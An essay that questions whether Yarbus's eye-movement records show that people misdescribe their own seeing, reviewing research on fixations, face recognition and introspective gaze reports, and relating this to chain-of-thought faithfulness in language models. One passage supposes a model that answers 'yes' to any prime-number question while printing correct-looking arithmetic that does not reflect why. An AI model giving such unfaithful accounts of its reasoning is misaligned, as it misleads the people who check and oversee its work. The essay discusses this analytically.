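# Can a language model's account of its reasoning reveal a serial process? The comparison with Yarbus's eye-movement records

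## What Yarbus recorded and the argument drawn from it

The human eye sees fine detail only in a small region at the centre of its gaze, so a person inspecting a picture looks at it in pieces. The eye stops at one spot, typically for a fifth to a third of a second, then jumps to another. Vision scientists call the stop a fixation and the jump a saccade. Viewers take in detail during fixations and do not notice that the image blurs during saccades.

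The Soviet scientist Alfred Yarbus (1914–1986) made some of the best-known records of this behaviour. They fill the last chapter of his book *Eye Movements and Vision*, published in Russian in 1965 and in English in 1967. Tatler, Wade and colleagues (2010), in *Yarbus, eye movements, and vision*, note that most textbooks on perception reprint figures from the book.

Yarbus's records have since been used in an argument about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. People feel that they see a face all at once, but their eyes look at one part at a time. If the impression of seeing can differ that much from what the eyes were doing, a language model's step-by-step explanation of an answer may also describe something other than the computation that produced the answer. The argument could fail in several places, including its first premise, because Yarbus's observers may never have said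 that they saw the face whole.

### The suction cap

Yarbus recorded eye movements by attaching a small mirror to the cornea. A beam of light reflected off the mirror and moved over photosensitive paper as the eye turned, leaving a continuous trace of where the eye went. Luria, Karpov and Yarbuss (1966) describe this setup in *Disturbances of active visual perception with lesions of the frontal lobes* (the journal spelled Yarbus with a second s).

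Suction kept the mirror in place. According to Rozhkova and Sobolevski (2015), in *Scientific Activity of Alfred Yarbus*, the engineer Vadim Chernyshov thought of using a suction cap and made the first one from rubber. Yarbus then devised more practical metal caps, with variants for particular experiments. Archibald (2008) describes the procedure in *Ways of Seeing*. Adhesive plaster pulled the eyelids back and an anaesthetic numbed the eye. The experimenter then fixed the cap and adjusted the mirror before the subject saw the picture. Yarbus advised against sessions of more than twelve minutes, and most of his subjects felt their corneas drying painfully after two or three.

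Yarbus was less interested in how people look at pictures than in what they see when an image stays still on the retina. With other versions of the cap, he could show a person an image that moved with the eye, so that it always fell on the same part of the retina. All visible differences in such an image disappeared within one to three seconds and did not return. Tatler and colleagues point out that he considered the chapter on these experiments the most important in the book. Readers have since mostly preferred the short chapter at the end.

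### Two faces and a painting

Two of the records in that last chapter show how an observer looked at a face without instructions. In one, the observer viewed a photographic portrait, "Girl from the Volga", for three minutes. In the other, the observer viewed a girl's face for one minute. Both times the gaze moved repeatedly around a triangle of eyes, nose and mouth, and it landed on the eyes more often than on any other feature. Wade (2020), in *Looking at Buswell's pictures*, quotes Yarbus's explanation that the eyes and lips are the most mobile and expressive parts of a face. Yarbus was surprised to find similar concentrations of gaze when people looked at a lion's head and at a sculpture of a gorilla.

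Yarbus also found repeated cycles with a more complicated picture. When he divided three-minute records into 25-second samples, each sample covered, "roughly speaking", one round of the picture's most important elements. With more viewing time, the eye returned to places it had already visited.

Two traces are too few to establish a rule about faces, and the triangle turns out not to be very general. Tatler and colleagues showed a portrait of the young Yarbus in military service to twenty people in Dundee, for 50 seconds each, and got usable records from eighteen. When the participants looked freely, the group as a whole favoured the mouth and one eye (the other eye lay in shadow). Some viewers cycled round the features much as Yarbus's observer had, but many did not. The portrait also included a hat and a torso, which may explain part of the difference. People told to remember the man's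 clothes spent less time on his face. An argument about serial looking requires only that viewers alternate between stops and jumps, and all of these viewers did.

The most famous records concern Repin's *The Unexpected Visitor*, painted in the 1880s, in which a man returns without warning to his family after a long imprisonment. Yarbus showed it to one person seven times, for three minutes each time. The first viewing was free. Before each of the others he gave the observer a task:

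- estimate the family's material circumstances
- give the ages of the people
- surmise what the family had been doing before the visitor came in
- remember the clothes
- remember the positions of the people and objects
- estimate how long the visitor had been away

The seven traces look very different. The viewer's eyes stayed almost entirely on the faces and the area near them when the question was about ages, but moved over the whole room when the task was to remember positions. Yarbus's explanation was that different parts of the picture contain different information, and people look at the parts that contain the information they need.

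One observer produced all seven traces, spending twenty-one minutes in total with a cap on the eye, though later authors often write as if a group had produced them. Yarbus separately recorded seven people looking at the painting freely, and their records were similar but not identical. He also recorded one person repeatedly, with a day or two between sessions, and those records resembled each other more than they resembled anyone else's.

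In 2009 DeAngelus and Pelz tested whether the effect of instructions held beyond Yarbus's single observer. They recorded 17 people who were naive to the experiment, using an eye tracker that left the head free. Participants chose how long to look, typically about a tenth of the time Yarbus had imposed. As Tatler and colleagues point out, the replication is evidence that the differences between instructions hold for a group, though some were much smaller than in Yarbus's classic figure.

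The finding also predates Yarbus's work. In 1935 Guy Buswell, an educational psychologist in Chicago, published a book with eye-movement records of 200 people looking at pictures. Wade recounts that Buswell had one person look at a picture of the Chicago Tribune Tower, then look again for somebody leaning out of a window, and got two quite different traces. Yarbus read no English and did not cite the book.

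### What the observers reported

To show that people misdescribe how they see, one needs their description to compare with the eye-movement record. Yarbus (1967) opens *Eye Movements During Perception of Complex Objects*, the final chapter of his book, with two beliefs about how the eye moves. Some people may think that it traces the outlines of an object, and others that it scans the whole surface fairly evenly. Neither is the belief that people see a face all at once. Yarbus also attributes these beliefs to people in general and doesn't mention the subjects whose eye movements he recorded.

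Neither that opening nor the later accounts of Yarbus's work by Tatler and colleagues, Wade, Archibald, and Rozhkova and Sobolevski include an observer's statement that the portrait appeared whole. On that evidence, the contrast between a whole face and a broken path combines the eye movements Yarbus recorded with an impression from everyday experience, which he did not measure.

The conditions in Yarbus's laboratory would also have made such reports hard to collect. Rozhkova and Sobolevski write that most of the subjects were his colleagues and that he usually let nobody else into the room during a session, so he was usually the only person there to write down any remark about how the picture looked. Because these colleagues were vision scientists and had their eyelids taped, their remarks would have been weak evidence about ordinary seeing.

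Yarbus comes closest to drawing the contrast himself in a passage that Wade quotes from an earlier part of the book. He writes that the eye cannot glide smoothly over a stationary object, though some readers may think it can, and that the small saccades are involuntary and "we are not aware of them". This remark is about eye movements that people in general fail to notice. Archibald does explicitly contrast what feels like a calm gaze at a distant tree with the jerky movements that make it up, but as an essayist writing forty years later.

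This does not make the everyday impression false. Most people would probably agree that a familiar face seems to be there as a whole. But nobody collected a report of that impression from the person whose eye movements were recorded, at the time of the recording and about the same picture. Without that, it is hard to tell whether the report contradicts the record or is about something else.

Stratton had made a proper comparison of the two sixty years before Yarbus's book came out. His 1902 paper, *Eye-Movements and the Aesthetics of Visual Form*, tested the theory that graceful curves please us because the eye moves gracefully along them. He put his subjects in a dark room and photographed the reflection of an arc lamp on the cornea while they ran their eyes along circles, rectangles and curves. As Stratton explained, the reflection does not copy the eye's motion exactly, but it can only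 stop suddenly if the eye stops. The traces were full of stops, and they showed the eye taking short cuts across the curves, landing beside the line and making hasty corrections.

One participant, subject N, saw her records after the experiments. Their irregularity greatly surprised her, because she had felt sure that she was following the lines with great exactness. Stratton called this "a most striking introspective illusion". He thought that attention runs smoothly along the line while the eye jumps, and that people mistake the movement of their attention for that of their eye. He reports such a remark from only one subject, which is little evidence of how common the error is; later researchers asked larger groups directly where they had looked. Still, her belief about the path of her eye disagrees with the record of that path. The story usually told about Yarbus does not include a viewer's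 belief about their eye movements to compare with the record.

### Reports of content and reports of process

Subject N's remark is a process report. It describes how someone came to see or conclude something, as do "my eyes followed the curve", "I looked at the mouth first" and "I guessed the age from the hair". "I saw a face" is a content report, which states what someone saw or concluded, such as that the woman looks tired or that the visitor has been away for years.

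An eye-movement record can directly contradict a report about the process of seeing, but it cannot contradict "I saw a face", because the face was there and the viewer did see it, whatever route the eye took. The sentence "I saw the whole face at once" is ambiguous. It may mean that the viewer ended up seeing a complete face, with no gaps where the eye had failed to stop, or that the seeing took a single step. Yarbus's traces are evidence only against the single-step claim, and much of the popular contrast's persuasiveness comes from conflating the two meanings.

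Luria and colleagues studied a patient whose case shows how little a content report may reveal. He was a 54-year-old railway worker with a tumour in the right frontal lobe, and they recorded his eye movements while he looked at Repin's painting under the same series of questions. A healthy person's trace changed with each question, but this patient's eyes stayed around one region whatever the question was. He talked readily throughout, saying that it was a room, that a soldier was back from the army, and that here was his wife. Every remark the paper prints is about the picture or the story behind it, not about how he was looking. Someone who heard only "that's a room" could not have guessed that his eyes had stayed around one region through every question.

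His mistakes were more revealing. When shown a picture of a man who had fallen through river ice, with a "Caution" sign nearby, he immediately said there was an infection. Luria and colleagues concluded that he had jumped from a single detail to the meaning of the scene. So although a content report doesn't describe the process behind it, it can be evidence about that process for a listener who knows the picture and can see what the speaker must have missed.

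### Two kinds of text from a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does calculations on the output of the layer before it. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes. A process is serial if its steps happen one after another, with each step able to depend on the one before, and parallel if its parts run at the same time.

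Two kinds of text can look like an account of how a model reached its answer. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the series of steps the model writes before the answer. An after-the-fact explanation is what the model writes when someone later asks how it got there. The two are not interchangeable, though people often treat them as if they were. Only the reasoning text could have helped to produce the answer, because the forward passes that produce the answer take it in, whereas the model writes the explanation after the answer already exists.

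An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, so an explanation can be sensible and true without being faithful. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), where "Cot" stands for "chain of thought", gives the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. The primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, the sum is 5, and the answer is yes. But suppose the model answers yes to any question about prime numbers. It could then print the correct arithmetic, or different arithmetic, and still answer yes. A reader who checked each line of the correct version would find no error but would be wrong about why the model answered yes.

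The distinction between content and process applies here too. "2 × 3 = 6" is a content report, while "I multiplied the two primes and compared the result with their sum" is a process report. After-the-fact explanations are mostly process reports. Reasoning text contains many lines of plain content, but readers often treat them as a process report by assuming that the model worked things out in the order on the page.

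Researchers who want to test a model's report of its process also need an equivalent of Yarbus's mirror. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity. They can also alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument from Yarbus to language models goes like this:

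1. A person who looks at a face has the impression of seeing it as a whole.
2. Records of the eye show that the person looked at the face in a sequence of separate fixations.
3. The person therefore recognised the face by a serial process.
4. The person's impression leaves that serial process out, so people's accounts of their own seeing can fail to match the process behind it.
5. A language model also reaches its answers by a process that has serial parts.
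6. A model's explanation stands to its computation roughly as a person's impression stands to the movements of the eye.
7. A model's step-by-step explanation may therefore describe something other than the computation behind its answer.

Step 1 comes from everyday experience. Step 2 comes from Yarbus, and he and his predecessors established it beyond serious doubt. Step 3 goes beyond the records, because a trace shows where the eye stopped but not what the brain had already worked out by then. The scanpath theory that Noton and Stark proposed in 1971 is one attempt to connect the two. Step 4 assumes that the impression is a report of the process. If "I saw the whole face" describes only what the person ended up seeing, the person has said nothing about the process and has made no mistake.

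Step 6 obscures a difference between the two cases. The viewer's account leaves out the many steps in the eye-movement record, whereas a language model's account lists steps that its computation may not have followed. A case in which people overlook a sequence is not obviously a guide to one in which a machine describes a sequence that never took place. The more general claim that an account can differ from the process it describes could still carry over.

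*The human visual system can inspire* (2025) makes the published argument closest to this one. It starts from the same fact, that people seem to see an entire scene although their eyes resolve only a small part of it at a time. It likens this to the way a language model's fluent text suggests a grasp of some wider context, and it compares the model's fabrications to the way the eye fills in areas where it has no information. Because that comparison is about how much a model appears to understand, it does not directly support step 6, which is about whether a model's account of its own working is accurate.

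The evidence the argument needs also depends on what "may" means in step 7. If the claim is only that an account can differ from the process behind it, one clear human case is enough to make the idea reasonable, and Stratton's subject N is a better one than anything in Yarbus. Showing that language models' explanations do differ from their computations, or usually do, requires experiments on the models, because records of human eye movements can't establish it.

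## Whether serial eye movements mean serial recognition

Step 3 of the argument treats the eye-movement record as a record of how the viewer recognised the face. But Yarbus recorded for three minutes, much longer than recognition takes. At two or three fixations a second, that is 360 to 540 fixations, and the viewer may have known after the first that the picture showed a girl's face. The record shows how recognition happened only if the brain recognises things by working through their parts in the order the eye visits them, an idea two researchers at Berkeley proposed in 1971.

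### The case for recognition in steps

In *Eye Movements and Visual Perception*, Noton and Stark (1971) thought that memory holds a collection of features for each object, and that the brain checks them one after another to recognise it. They were arguing against the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people recognise an object as a whole, by matching it in a single operation with one undivided representation in memory.

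Part of their evidence came from experiments in which people searched an array of figures for a memorised target. Each figure was small enough to take in with one fixation, so the eye hardly needed to move. On average, people took longer to recognise the target than to reject any other figure, and longer to recognise a complicated target than a simple one. Both results make sense if the brain checks features in turn, because it can reject a wrong figure at the first mismatch but has to check every feature of the right one. If it matched the whole figure in one operation, accepting and rejecting should presumably take the same time.

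The rest of the evidence came from eye movements. Noton and Stark noticed that in Yarbus's record of someone looking at a bust of Nefertiti, the eye seemed to follow regular routes from feature to feature. Most of Yarbus's recordings didn't preserve the full order of the fixations, so Noton and Stark made their own, using line drawings. Their viewers' eyes kept returning to a fixed route of about ten fixations, which took three to five seconds. They called this route a scanpath. It differed from picture to picture for the same person, so a general habit such as reading direction could not explain it. It also differed from person to person for the same picture, so the drawing's features alone probably didn't explain it either.

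They proposed that memory stores a picture as a "feature ring", in which each feature is followed by the eye movement that leads to the next one. Recognising the picture means going round the ring again. If so, the eye should repeat its old route when the person sees the picture again. To test this, they had people study five drawings for 20 seconds each, then showed them the same drawings mixed with five new ones for five seconds each. The old route, or scanpath, reappeared in about 65% of the recognition viewings.

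That is a high figure, given how many routes round a drawing are possible. The other 35% is hard to explain if recognition happens by following the route, and Noton and Stark suggested that the ring might also store some alternative routes. A bigger difficulty is the way they showed the drawings. The pictures were large and close, with thin lines, and a weak projector threw them onto a screen in a lit room. Noton and Stark chose this setup so that viewers would have to look straight at each feature. They acknowledged that it forced people to look serially, and that their results did not prove that recognition is serial under normal conditions.

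For objects that fit within a single fixation, they suggested that attention moves around the features while the eye stays still. They may be right, but then the serial process the theory requires can occur without appearing in an eye-movement record.

### Recognising a face in one or two fixations

Later experiments limited how many fixations a person could make. Hsiao and Cottrell (2008), in *Two Fixations Suffice in Face Recognition*, had people study a series of faces and then pick them out from new ones. During this test, they allowed one, two, three or unlimited fixations on each face. As Hsiao explains in *Can You Recognize a Face with a Single Glance?*, they enforced the limit by replacing the face with an average of all the faces in the study while the viewer's eye was mid-jump. People did better with two fixations than with one, but no better with more than two.

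Two fixations are far too few for a ten-step scanpath. Their positions also don't fit a feature-by-feature check, since the first landed just left of the centre of the nose and the second near its centre. Viewers typically didn't look at the eyes until the third fixation, when further looking no longer helped them.

But the second fixation did help, even when total viewing time was the same. So the Gestalt picture of a single operation isn't quite right for this task either. In UC San Diego's *When You Look at a Face, You Look Nose First* (2008), Cottrell attributes the benefit to a small shift of the eye, which moves the face across the retina and activates different neurons. On this explanation, the viewer takes two slightly different samples of the whole face.

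People can also identify faces without moving their eyes. In *Idiosyncratic Eye‐Movement Patterns to Faces Are Associated With Differences in Neural Processing*, Zhong, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) had 46 people keep their gaze on one point of a face for either 250 or 500 milliseconds. The participants then had to find that face among four or say that it was missing. Doubling the time made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who usually look at the eyes did better when they fixated an eye than when they fixated the nose, while people who usually look lower down did about equally well from either position.

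When people can move their eyes freely, they also seem able to recognize faces about equally well with different patterns of fixations. *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing* reports that changing where the eye started greatly changed the fixation pattern, but recognition performance stayed very similar. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the path of the eye is the process of recognition.

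Eye movements matter more when someone is learning a face than when they are recognising it. Arizpe, Noles and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Movement Dynamics Differ between Encoding and Recognition of Faces*, showed 31 people 48 faces, half for one second each and half for five. One second allowed two or three fixations. Participants later recognised the faces they had studied for five seconds more accurately, but extra time during the recognition test didn't help. If recognition replayed the eye movements made during learning, the same number of fixations should be enough for both. Arizpe and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people recognised 81.3% of faces when they had been free to look around them during learning, but only 52.5% when they had to keep looking at the centre.

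They conclude that people combine details of a new face from many fixations into a single representation, which one or two fixations can later activate as a whole. Yarbus's observers looked at one portrait for minutes, with no recognition test, so their task was much closer to studying a face than to recognising one.

Scenes are a similar case. In 1996 Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds, which is too short for the eye to move, and found that people could usually tell whether there was an animal in them. Greene and Oliva later found that people can tell what kind of place a photograph shows after seeing it for less than a tenth of a second. Someone seeing Repin's painting for the first time could probably tell within one fixation that it shows people in a room, though remembering where everybody is standing takes longer.

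### What whole-face effects add

Short exposures show that recognition can be fast, but not whether the brain judges the parts of a face separately. Two effects suggest that it doesn't. In the inversion effect, turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, although every feature is still there. The effect is larger for faces than for most other objects. The composite effect appears when people are told to ignore the bottom halves of two faces and judge whether the top halves are the same. Identical top halves tend to look different if the bottom halves come from different people, so people evidently find it hard to ignore the bottom halves. Sliding the bottom halves sideways makes the judgement easier.

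Psychologists call this holistic processing, and many regard it as a hallmark of how people see faces. The evidence on how much it contributes to recognition is mixed. Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which people with a larger composite effect recognised faces better, and others that did not find this.

The effects show that one part of a face influences how people see another. A serial process could also produce this influence if the result of each step affected the next, so the effects alone don't establish whether recognition is serial. Together with recognition from a quarter of a second's exposure, though, they make it unlikely that recognition depends on inspecting items one by one with the eyes.

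### Why response times do not settle the matter

The recognition-time experiments don't settle whether recognition is serial within a single fixation, because a parallel process can produce the same results. Suppose the brain compares all the features of a figure at once, and some comparisons take longer than others. It can reject the figure as soon as any feature fails to match, but it can't accept the figure until the slowest comparison has finished, so accepting takes longer than rejecting. More complicated figures also take longer, because the slowest of ten comparisons is usually slower than the slowest of three.

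Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argues that when response time rises in a straight line with the number of items, this shows only that capacity is limited. Many psychologists had assumed it meant that people process the items one at a time. A serial process has limited capacity, but so does a parallel process that slows down as items are added.

Suppose there are four items, and each takes 50 milliseconds on average, with exponentially distributed times. This means an unfinished item is equally likely to finish in any given millisecond, however long it has already taken. A serial process will need an average of 4 × 50 = 200 milliseconds for all four.

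A parallel process with the same total capacity starts on all four items at once, so each gets a quarter of the capacity and would take 200 milliseconds on average. Because any of the four could finish first, the average wait for the first is 200 ÷ 4 = 50 milliseconds. The process then divides its full capacity among the remaining three. Each would now take another 150 milliseconds on average, so the average wait for the next to finish is 150 ÷ 3 = 50 milliseconds. The last two waits are 100 ÷ 2 = 50 and 50 ÷ 1 = 50 milliseconds, and the average total is again 200 milliseconds.

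The two processes produce the same full distribution of response times, as well as the same average, because in both cases the total is the sum of four independent waits with the same distribution. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the total times alone which process produced them, however many trials they run.

The table compares these two processes with a parallel process of unlimited capacity, which handles every item at full speed however many there are. Its average time still rises with the number of items, because it finishes only when the slowest item does.

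| Number of items | Serial | Parallel, fixed capacity shared out again | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 2 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 75 ms |
| 3 | 150 ms | 150 ms | 92 ms |
| 4 | 200 ms | 200 ms | 104 ms |

Townsend thought better tests could help answer the question, and he describes several. In one, every item in the display is a target and people respond as soon as they find any of them. Adding targets should not change response times if the process is serial, but it should shorten them for many parallel processes. This test wouldn't distinguish the fixed-capacity process in the table from a serial one, because it finishes its first item in 50 milliseconds on average however many items there are. Another test interrupts people partway through. A serial process should leave at most one item half-finished, whereas a parallel process can leave several.

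A third test compares showing, say, five items together for 200 milliseconds with showing each one alone for 200 milliseconds. A serial process would have only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so accuracy should be lower than when each appears alone. The results of the experiments Townsend cites favoured parallel processing. He also describes pattern-matching experiments in which people seemed able to process simple patterns in parallel but complicated ones only serially, so vision may be parallel for some tasks and serial for others.

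More recent results are mixed. In the Psychonomic Society's *"Popout" and the Airbus A380*, Lewandowsky describes a 2015 study in which Moran and colleagues fitted a serial and a parallel model to the whole distribution of response times in several classic search experiments. The serial model fitted better each time, though the two were close. This was true even when the target was a different colour from everything else and people found it equally fast however many other items there were. A serial process can produce these constant search times if the odd colour draws attention to the target first.

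So some recognition may well be serial. But the steps in Moran's model are shifts of attention between items, and a record of fixations doesn't show whether those shifts took place.

### Parallel within a fixation, serial between fixations

Ordinary looking may also combine serial and parallel processing at different scales. Hulleman and Olivers (2015), in *The impending demise of the item in visual search*, argue that theories of search should take the fixation as their basic unit, instead of the individual item. When the eye stops, the viewer processes in parallel all the items within an area that Hulleman and Olivers call the functional field of view. If the target isn't among them, the eye moves on and the viewer processes another group. This field is smaller when the target is hard to tell from the other items, so hard searches take more fixations.

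Suppose a display has 24 items and each fixation lasts 250 milliseconds. If the viewer can process eight items at a time, three fixations cover the display in 750 milliseconds. If the items are so alike that the viewer can process only two at a time, covering the display takes twelve fixations and three seconds. In both cases a larger display takes longer to search, even though the viewer never processes the items within a fixation one by one.

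This would also explain why Noton and Stark found such orderly scanpaths. Their faint, oversized drawings would have given viewers a very small functional field, limiting each fixation to little more than one feature. A clearly visible face at a normal distance is much easier to recognise, and most of what a viewer needs may fit into one field. The eye would still move in steps, but each fixation could take in the whole face.

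### Reading the viewer's task from the record

If a record of eye movements revealed the process in the viewer's mind, it should at least reveal what the viewer was trying to do. Yarbus's seven traces of Repin's painting look different enough to suggest that it does, but anyone looking at his figure already knows which question goes with which trace. A stricter test is to hide the questions and try to infer them from the eye movements.

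Greene and colleagues tried this in 2012. Their participants looked at photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks, and the researchers used a computer classifier to try to identify the task from features of the eye-movement records. The classifier could identify the photograph and the viewer at better than chance, but neither it nor human judges who saw the scanpaths could identify the task.

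Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same data with a different classifier, which identified the task correctly 34.12% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then recorded the eye movements of 21 people looking at 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, under Yarbus's seven questions. The classifier was right 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% for guessing. Both results are statistically significant, so the records contain some information about the task, and the earlier failure came at least partly from the method of analysis, although the classifier was still wrong about three times in four on Yarbus's own questions.

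Some other tasks are easier to tell apart. In *Scanpath modeling and classification with hidden Markov models*, a classifier separated free viewing, searching for an object and judging which parts of a picture stand out with 55.9% accuracy, where chance was 33.3%. But in *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, a classifier was used to tell whether people at a roadside were judging a vehicle's speed or its time of arrival, and it beat the baseline for only two of 14 participants, although another classifier identified the person a record came from 31% of the time, against a baseline of 9%.

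Failing to decode a task from eye movements doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a better classifier may find it, as happened with Greene's data. But a task such as "estimate their ages" is much coarser than the process of recognising a face. If the eye-movement record only weakly indicates the task, it is a poor basis for claims about the steps of recognition.

### What the record does establish

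Yarbus's records establish the order in which a viewer looked at parts of the picture. That order puts some limits on what the viewer could have known and when. For example, someone can't have used the fine detail of a face in the corner of the painting before their eye got close to it. An answer that depends on details from several parts of the room has to draw on several fixations, so in that case the serial movement of the eye matters to the result.

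The impression of seeing a face as a whole could still be accurate. The viewer could have recognised the face in the first fixation or two and then spent three minutes looking at its parts. Yarbus's evidence therefore doesn't establish step 3 of the argument, that a serial record means serial recognition, and for faces the experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Step 4 then loses its main example, because it requires a serial process that is missing from the viewer's impression.

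## What people can report about their own looking

Step 4 of the argument requires a case in which people's account of their own seeing fails to match the process behind it, and that case doesn't have to come from Yarbus's portraits. One part of the process, the path of the eye, can be recorded by a machine. Stratton's subject N is one such case, because she was wrong about the path of her own eye. Since 2013, several groups of psychologists have asked larger numbers of people where they had just looked and compared the answers with recordings.

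People's answers about their own looking are often wrong, which supports step 4 better than Yarbus's records could. But some answers are right, and psychologists disagree about how people arrive at them.

### Access and inference

Someone who has just seen a photograph of a kitchen might say "I looked at the kettle". They may remember looking at it, which is access to the process, or they may remember only that there was a kettle and infer that they must have looked at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists directness among the conditions for introspection. By that condition, a conclusion drawn from facts about the outside world isn't introspective.

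An inferred report can still be true. People have usually looked at the things they remember, so their guess about the kettle will often be right, but they will sound just as confident when it is wrong.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly infer the reasons for what they do, citing evidence that people were unaware of many of the biases in their choices. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what one asks and when. They held that a report can be accurate if it concerns something relevant to the task that is still in working memory, the small store of what a person currently has in mind, but that people can't report a process that never passes through that store.

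*Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search* (Marti, Bayet and Dehaene, 2015) describes mixed evidence on how accurately people can report their own mental processes. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people justified decisions they had never made. People can estimate their own response times quite well, but when they do two tasks in quick succession, they don't notice that they are slower on the second. Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain this if the delay arises outside working memory.

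### Clicking on the places

Marti and colleagues wanted to test Ericsson and Simon's theory on a task with many steps. Eleven people searched for a red T among green Ts, green Ls and red Ls. Each screen showed 4, 12 or 20 letters, and the red T was present half the time. After a participant answered "present" or "absent", the same letters reappeared and the participant clicked on each place they thought they had fixated. Participants could erase their clicks and start again.

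A computer then matched each fixation to the nearest click if the two were close enough, ignoring the order. About 55% of fixations had a matching click. When the researchers compared the clicks with eye movements from a randomly chosen trial with the same number of letters, only 22% matched.

The participants could have produced this result without remembering where they looked. Red letters attract the eyes of anyone searching for a red T, and the participants could see the letters again while they clicked, so they could have chosen the places where a sensible person would have looked.

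To check whether people remembered the particular search they had just done, Marti and colleagues showed every display twice, at least five trials apart, without telling the participants. They then compared the clicks from one viewing with the eye movements from the other. If people remembered the particular search, their clicks should match the eye movements from the same viewing better than those from the other. But 53% of fixations from the other viewing matched, almost as many as from the same viewing. So the click locations gave no evidence that people remembered the particular search.

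The order of the clicks did depend on the particular search. Suppose a display has red letters A, B, C and D, and a viewer looks at them in that order the first time. The second time, the viewer looks at D, C, B and A, then clicks on D, C and B. These clicks match three of the four fixations in each viewing, but they follow the order of the second viewing and reverse the order of the first.

Marti and colleagues compared the reported order of fixations with the recorded order using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.63 for the right viewing and 0.11 for the other viewing. They calculated it only for trials with three to seven matched fixations, about 36% of the total, so it is weak evidence about the searches that people reported worst.

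The repeated displays also helped to test whether people simply click more often after a search that felt long. When participants made more fixations in one viewing of a display than in the other, they tended to report more fixations, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in response time. People evidently knew something about the search besides how long it took.

Clarke, Mahon and colleagues are not convinced that this was memory for eye movements, as they explain in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*. Marti's participants knew that they would have to report, so they could have searched in a pattern that was easy to reproduce. Someone who remembers "clockwise from the top this time" can click in roughly the right order without remembering any fixations. Marti and colleagues had compared these searches with others that needed no report. When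 people had to report, they took 145 milliseconds longer and looked at red letters more often, but the number of fixations and the length of the jumps hardly changed. Clarke and colleagues reply that small changes of strategy are hard to detect.

The repeated displays can't settle this disagreement. They rule out a strategy that depends only on the letters, because the letters were the same both times, but the person could still have chosen a plan afresh on each trial and then remembered it. Ericsson and Simon would presumably count a report of that plan as sound, because the plan had been in working memory, even though it wouldn't be a report of what the eye did.

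### Fixations left out and fixations added

Marti's participants left almost half of their fixations out of their reports. They omitted 42% when they had made one to three fixations and 55% when they had made seven or more, so limited memory is part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes omitted the only fixation they had made. The omitted fixations landed on red letters less often than the reported ones, were further from any letter and tended to involve sharper changes of direction. Marti and colleagues suggest that some were automatic movements outside the person's plan, and that the person forgot others.

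People also clicked on places where they had not looked, so about 31% of reported fixations had no match in the recording. These false reports tended to be on red letters, as the search strategy would require, so they weren't random. Each false report was also associated with about 137 milliseconds of extra search time, compared with 204 milliseconds for each correctly reported fixation.

Marti and colleagues speculate that the person's attention moved to the letter while their eye stayed where it was. This shift of attention would take time, and the person might mistake it for an eye movement. In an earlier experiment by Zelinsky and colleagues, people who searched almost entirely without moving their eyes still reported a "strong subjective impression of moving their eyes". Stratton had explained subject N's mistake in much the same way.

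If attention did move while the eye stayed still, the fixations around a false report should last longer, and they did (206 milliseconds against 182). But even if the fixations before and after a false report were both 24 milliseconds longer, that would account for only 48 of the 137 milliseconds. The calculation of search time also included only the reported fixations, true and false. If people made more false reports on trials where they also missed more fixations, the missed ones could explain some of the extra time. So shifts of attention may explain some false reports, but it's hard to say how many.

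These false reports weaken one objection to step 6 of the argument, that viewers leave steps out whereas a language model may add them, because Marti's participants both left steps out and added them. If the attention explanation is right, some of the added steps really happened, as shifts of attention, and the participants were wrong only in thinking that their eyes had moved.

### Recognising one's own gaze

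Recognising something is usually easier than reproducing it, so people might recognise their own eye movements when shown them. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, showed people 48 photographs for two and a half seconds each. About ten minutes later, participants took a surprise test. They saw each photograph twice, side by side, with dots marking a different set of fixations on each copy, and had to choose their own.

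Participants did well at picking out their own fixations, shown as dots, when the other dots were random. They did nearly as well when the other dots were their own fixations from a different photograph. But people can solve both versions by choosing the dots that fall on objects. When the other dots came from another person looking at the same photograph, accuracy fell to 55%. The difference from the 50% expected by guessing was statistically significant, though many of the 15 participants in this version thought they were guessing.

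Foulsham and Kingstone suggested that people sometimes remember an object and infer that they must have looked at it. Clarke and colleagues designed three experiments to find out how much of people's accuracy comes from inferences like this.

In one study, people searched crowded cartoons from the *Where's Wally?* books for a target described in a recording. The target might be a man, described as holding a red vase or as being next to a landmark such as a sphinx, or it might be the landmark itself. Participants later saw two gaze paths drawn on each cartoon, their own and another person's, and had to say which was theirs. When both people had looked for the same thing, participants did no better than chance, even if the two sets of instructions had been worded differently. When one had looked for the man and the other for the landmark, accuracy was between 64% and 77%.

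We would expect this if people remember what they were looking for and choose the path that seems to lead there. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two people's paths are also easier to tell apart when their targets differ. Clarke and colleagues answer that participants often chose the wrong path even when the two paths were obviously different.

Another experiment separated remembering an object from remembering looking at it. People saw a photograph for three seconds, named about five things in it, and were sometimes asked whether they had looked directly at a particular object. They typically said yes 88% of the time if they had looked at the object and named it, and 24% of the time if they had looked at it but not named it.

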